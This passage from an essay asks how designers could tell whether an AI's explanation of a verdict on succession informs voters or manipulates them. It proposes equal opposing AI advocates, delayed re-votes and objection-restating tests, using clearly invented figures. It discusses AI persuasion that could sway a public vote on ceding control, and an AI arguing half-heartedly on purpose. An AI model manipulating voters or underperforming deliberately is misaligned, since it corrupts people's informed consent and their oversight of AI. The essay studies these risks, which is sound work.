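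A commenter on the same post illustrates the difference between help and manipulation with someone looking for the prime factors of an enormous number. A stranger suggests a factor, and the person divides and finds that it works. The stranger then hypnotises them into believing that the answer is 2 × 2. The person feels better informed both times. They can check the arithmetic by dividing again, but voters who have accepted an argument about succession need some other way to tell whether they were helped or manipulated.

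### Telling understanding from persuasion

The most direct test is to have an equally skilled advocate argue for the opposite verdict. In an invented example, the designers randomly divide 4,000 people into two groups. An AI explains the verdict to the first group, and 62% then support succession. The second group hears the same explanation, but also hears a second AI argue against succession for as long and with as many factual claims. Half of the second group hears the argument against succession first. Across the whole second group, 48% support succession.

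With 2,000 people in each group, the 14-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 17 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly a quarter of the support in the first group depended on hearing only one side, so the designers shouldn't report 62% as ratification. The second group's 48% has a margin of error of about two points either way, so a bare majority is still possible but a two-thirds majority isn't.

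The drop doesn't show that succession is wrong, since a skilled AI might argue well for anything. To check for this, the designers could run the same test on a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism. If an equally skilled opponent also reduced belief in the correct answer by 14 points, the original drop would mostly reflect the AI's ability to create doubt. If belief hardly moved, the original drop would more likely be due to weaknesses in the case for succession.

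British Columbia came close to trying this in 2009, when it held a second referendum on the assembly's proposal, with public money for campaigns on both sides. Support fell from 57.7% in the first referendum to 39%. Four years had passed and the wording of the question had changed, so the money may not explain the fall.

Making the two advocates equal would take some work. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. A model trained to keep humans in charge might argue only weakly for succession. The designers could use several models and have each argue both sides to different groups. They should also slow the AI down to human speed and check every claim beforehand, because voters can't be relied on to notice false ones.

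Repeating the vote after a delay can show whether the persuasion has worn off. If the explanation raised support for succession from 49% to 62%, and the effect then shrank in the same proportion as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, support would be about 51% ten months later. The wait should last months, since most of the change that Lyu and colleagues measured was still there after two weeks. People also forget good arguments, so the designers could let them reread both cases before they vote again. The designers would need to limit one-sided AI conversations during the wait, because nobody has tested whether repeated conversations keep the effect going. Even if the majority stayed stable, that might only be because the persuasion lasted.

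Asking people to restate the strongest objection comes closer to testing what Hills means by understanding. A supporter of succession might have to explain why a religious believer considers it a betrayal of a duty to God, and believers would judge whether the explanation was fair. Someone who had only been overwhelmed with claims would probably reply that opponents are afraid of change. Examiners could make memorised answers less useful by changing the case, for example by supposing that the successors felt nothing, and asking whether the person would still vote yes and why.

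Nobody should have to pass such a test to vote. Southern states in the US used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and whoever graded a test on succession would have the same power to exclude people. The designers could instead test a random sample of voters and publish the results alongside the vote. If 62% voted yes but only a fifth of the supporters in the sample could state a serious objection to their own position, people would have a good reason to wait and vote again.

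A rejection of the verdict needs the same scrutiny as an approval. If an AI trained to defer to humans had explained the verdict half-heartedly, or had spent months discussing moral rules with voters, it could be as responsible for a large no vote as for a large yes vote. The designers would then have to find a better advocate for succession and ask again, and opponents of succession would understandably see that as a refusal to accept the result.
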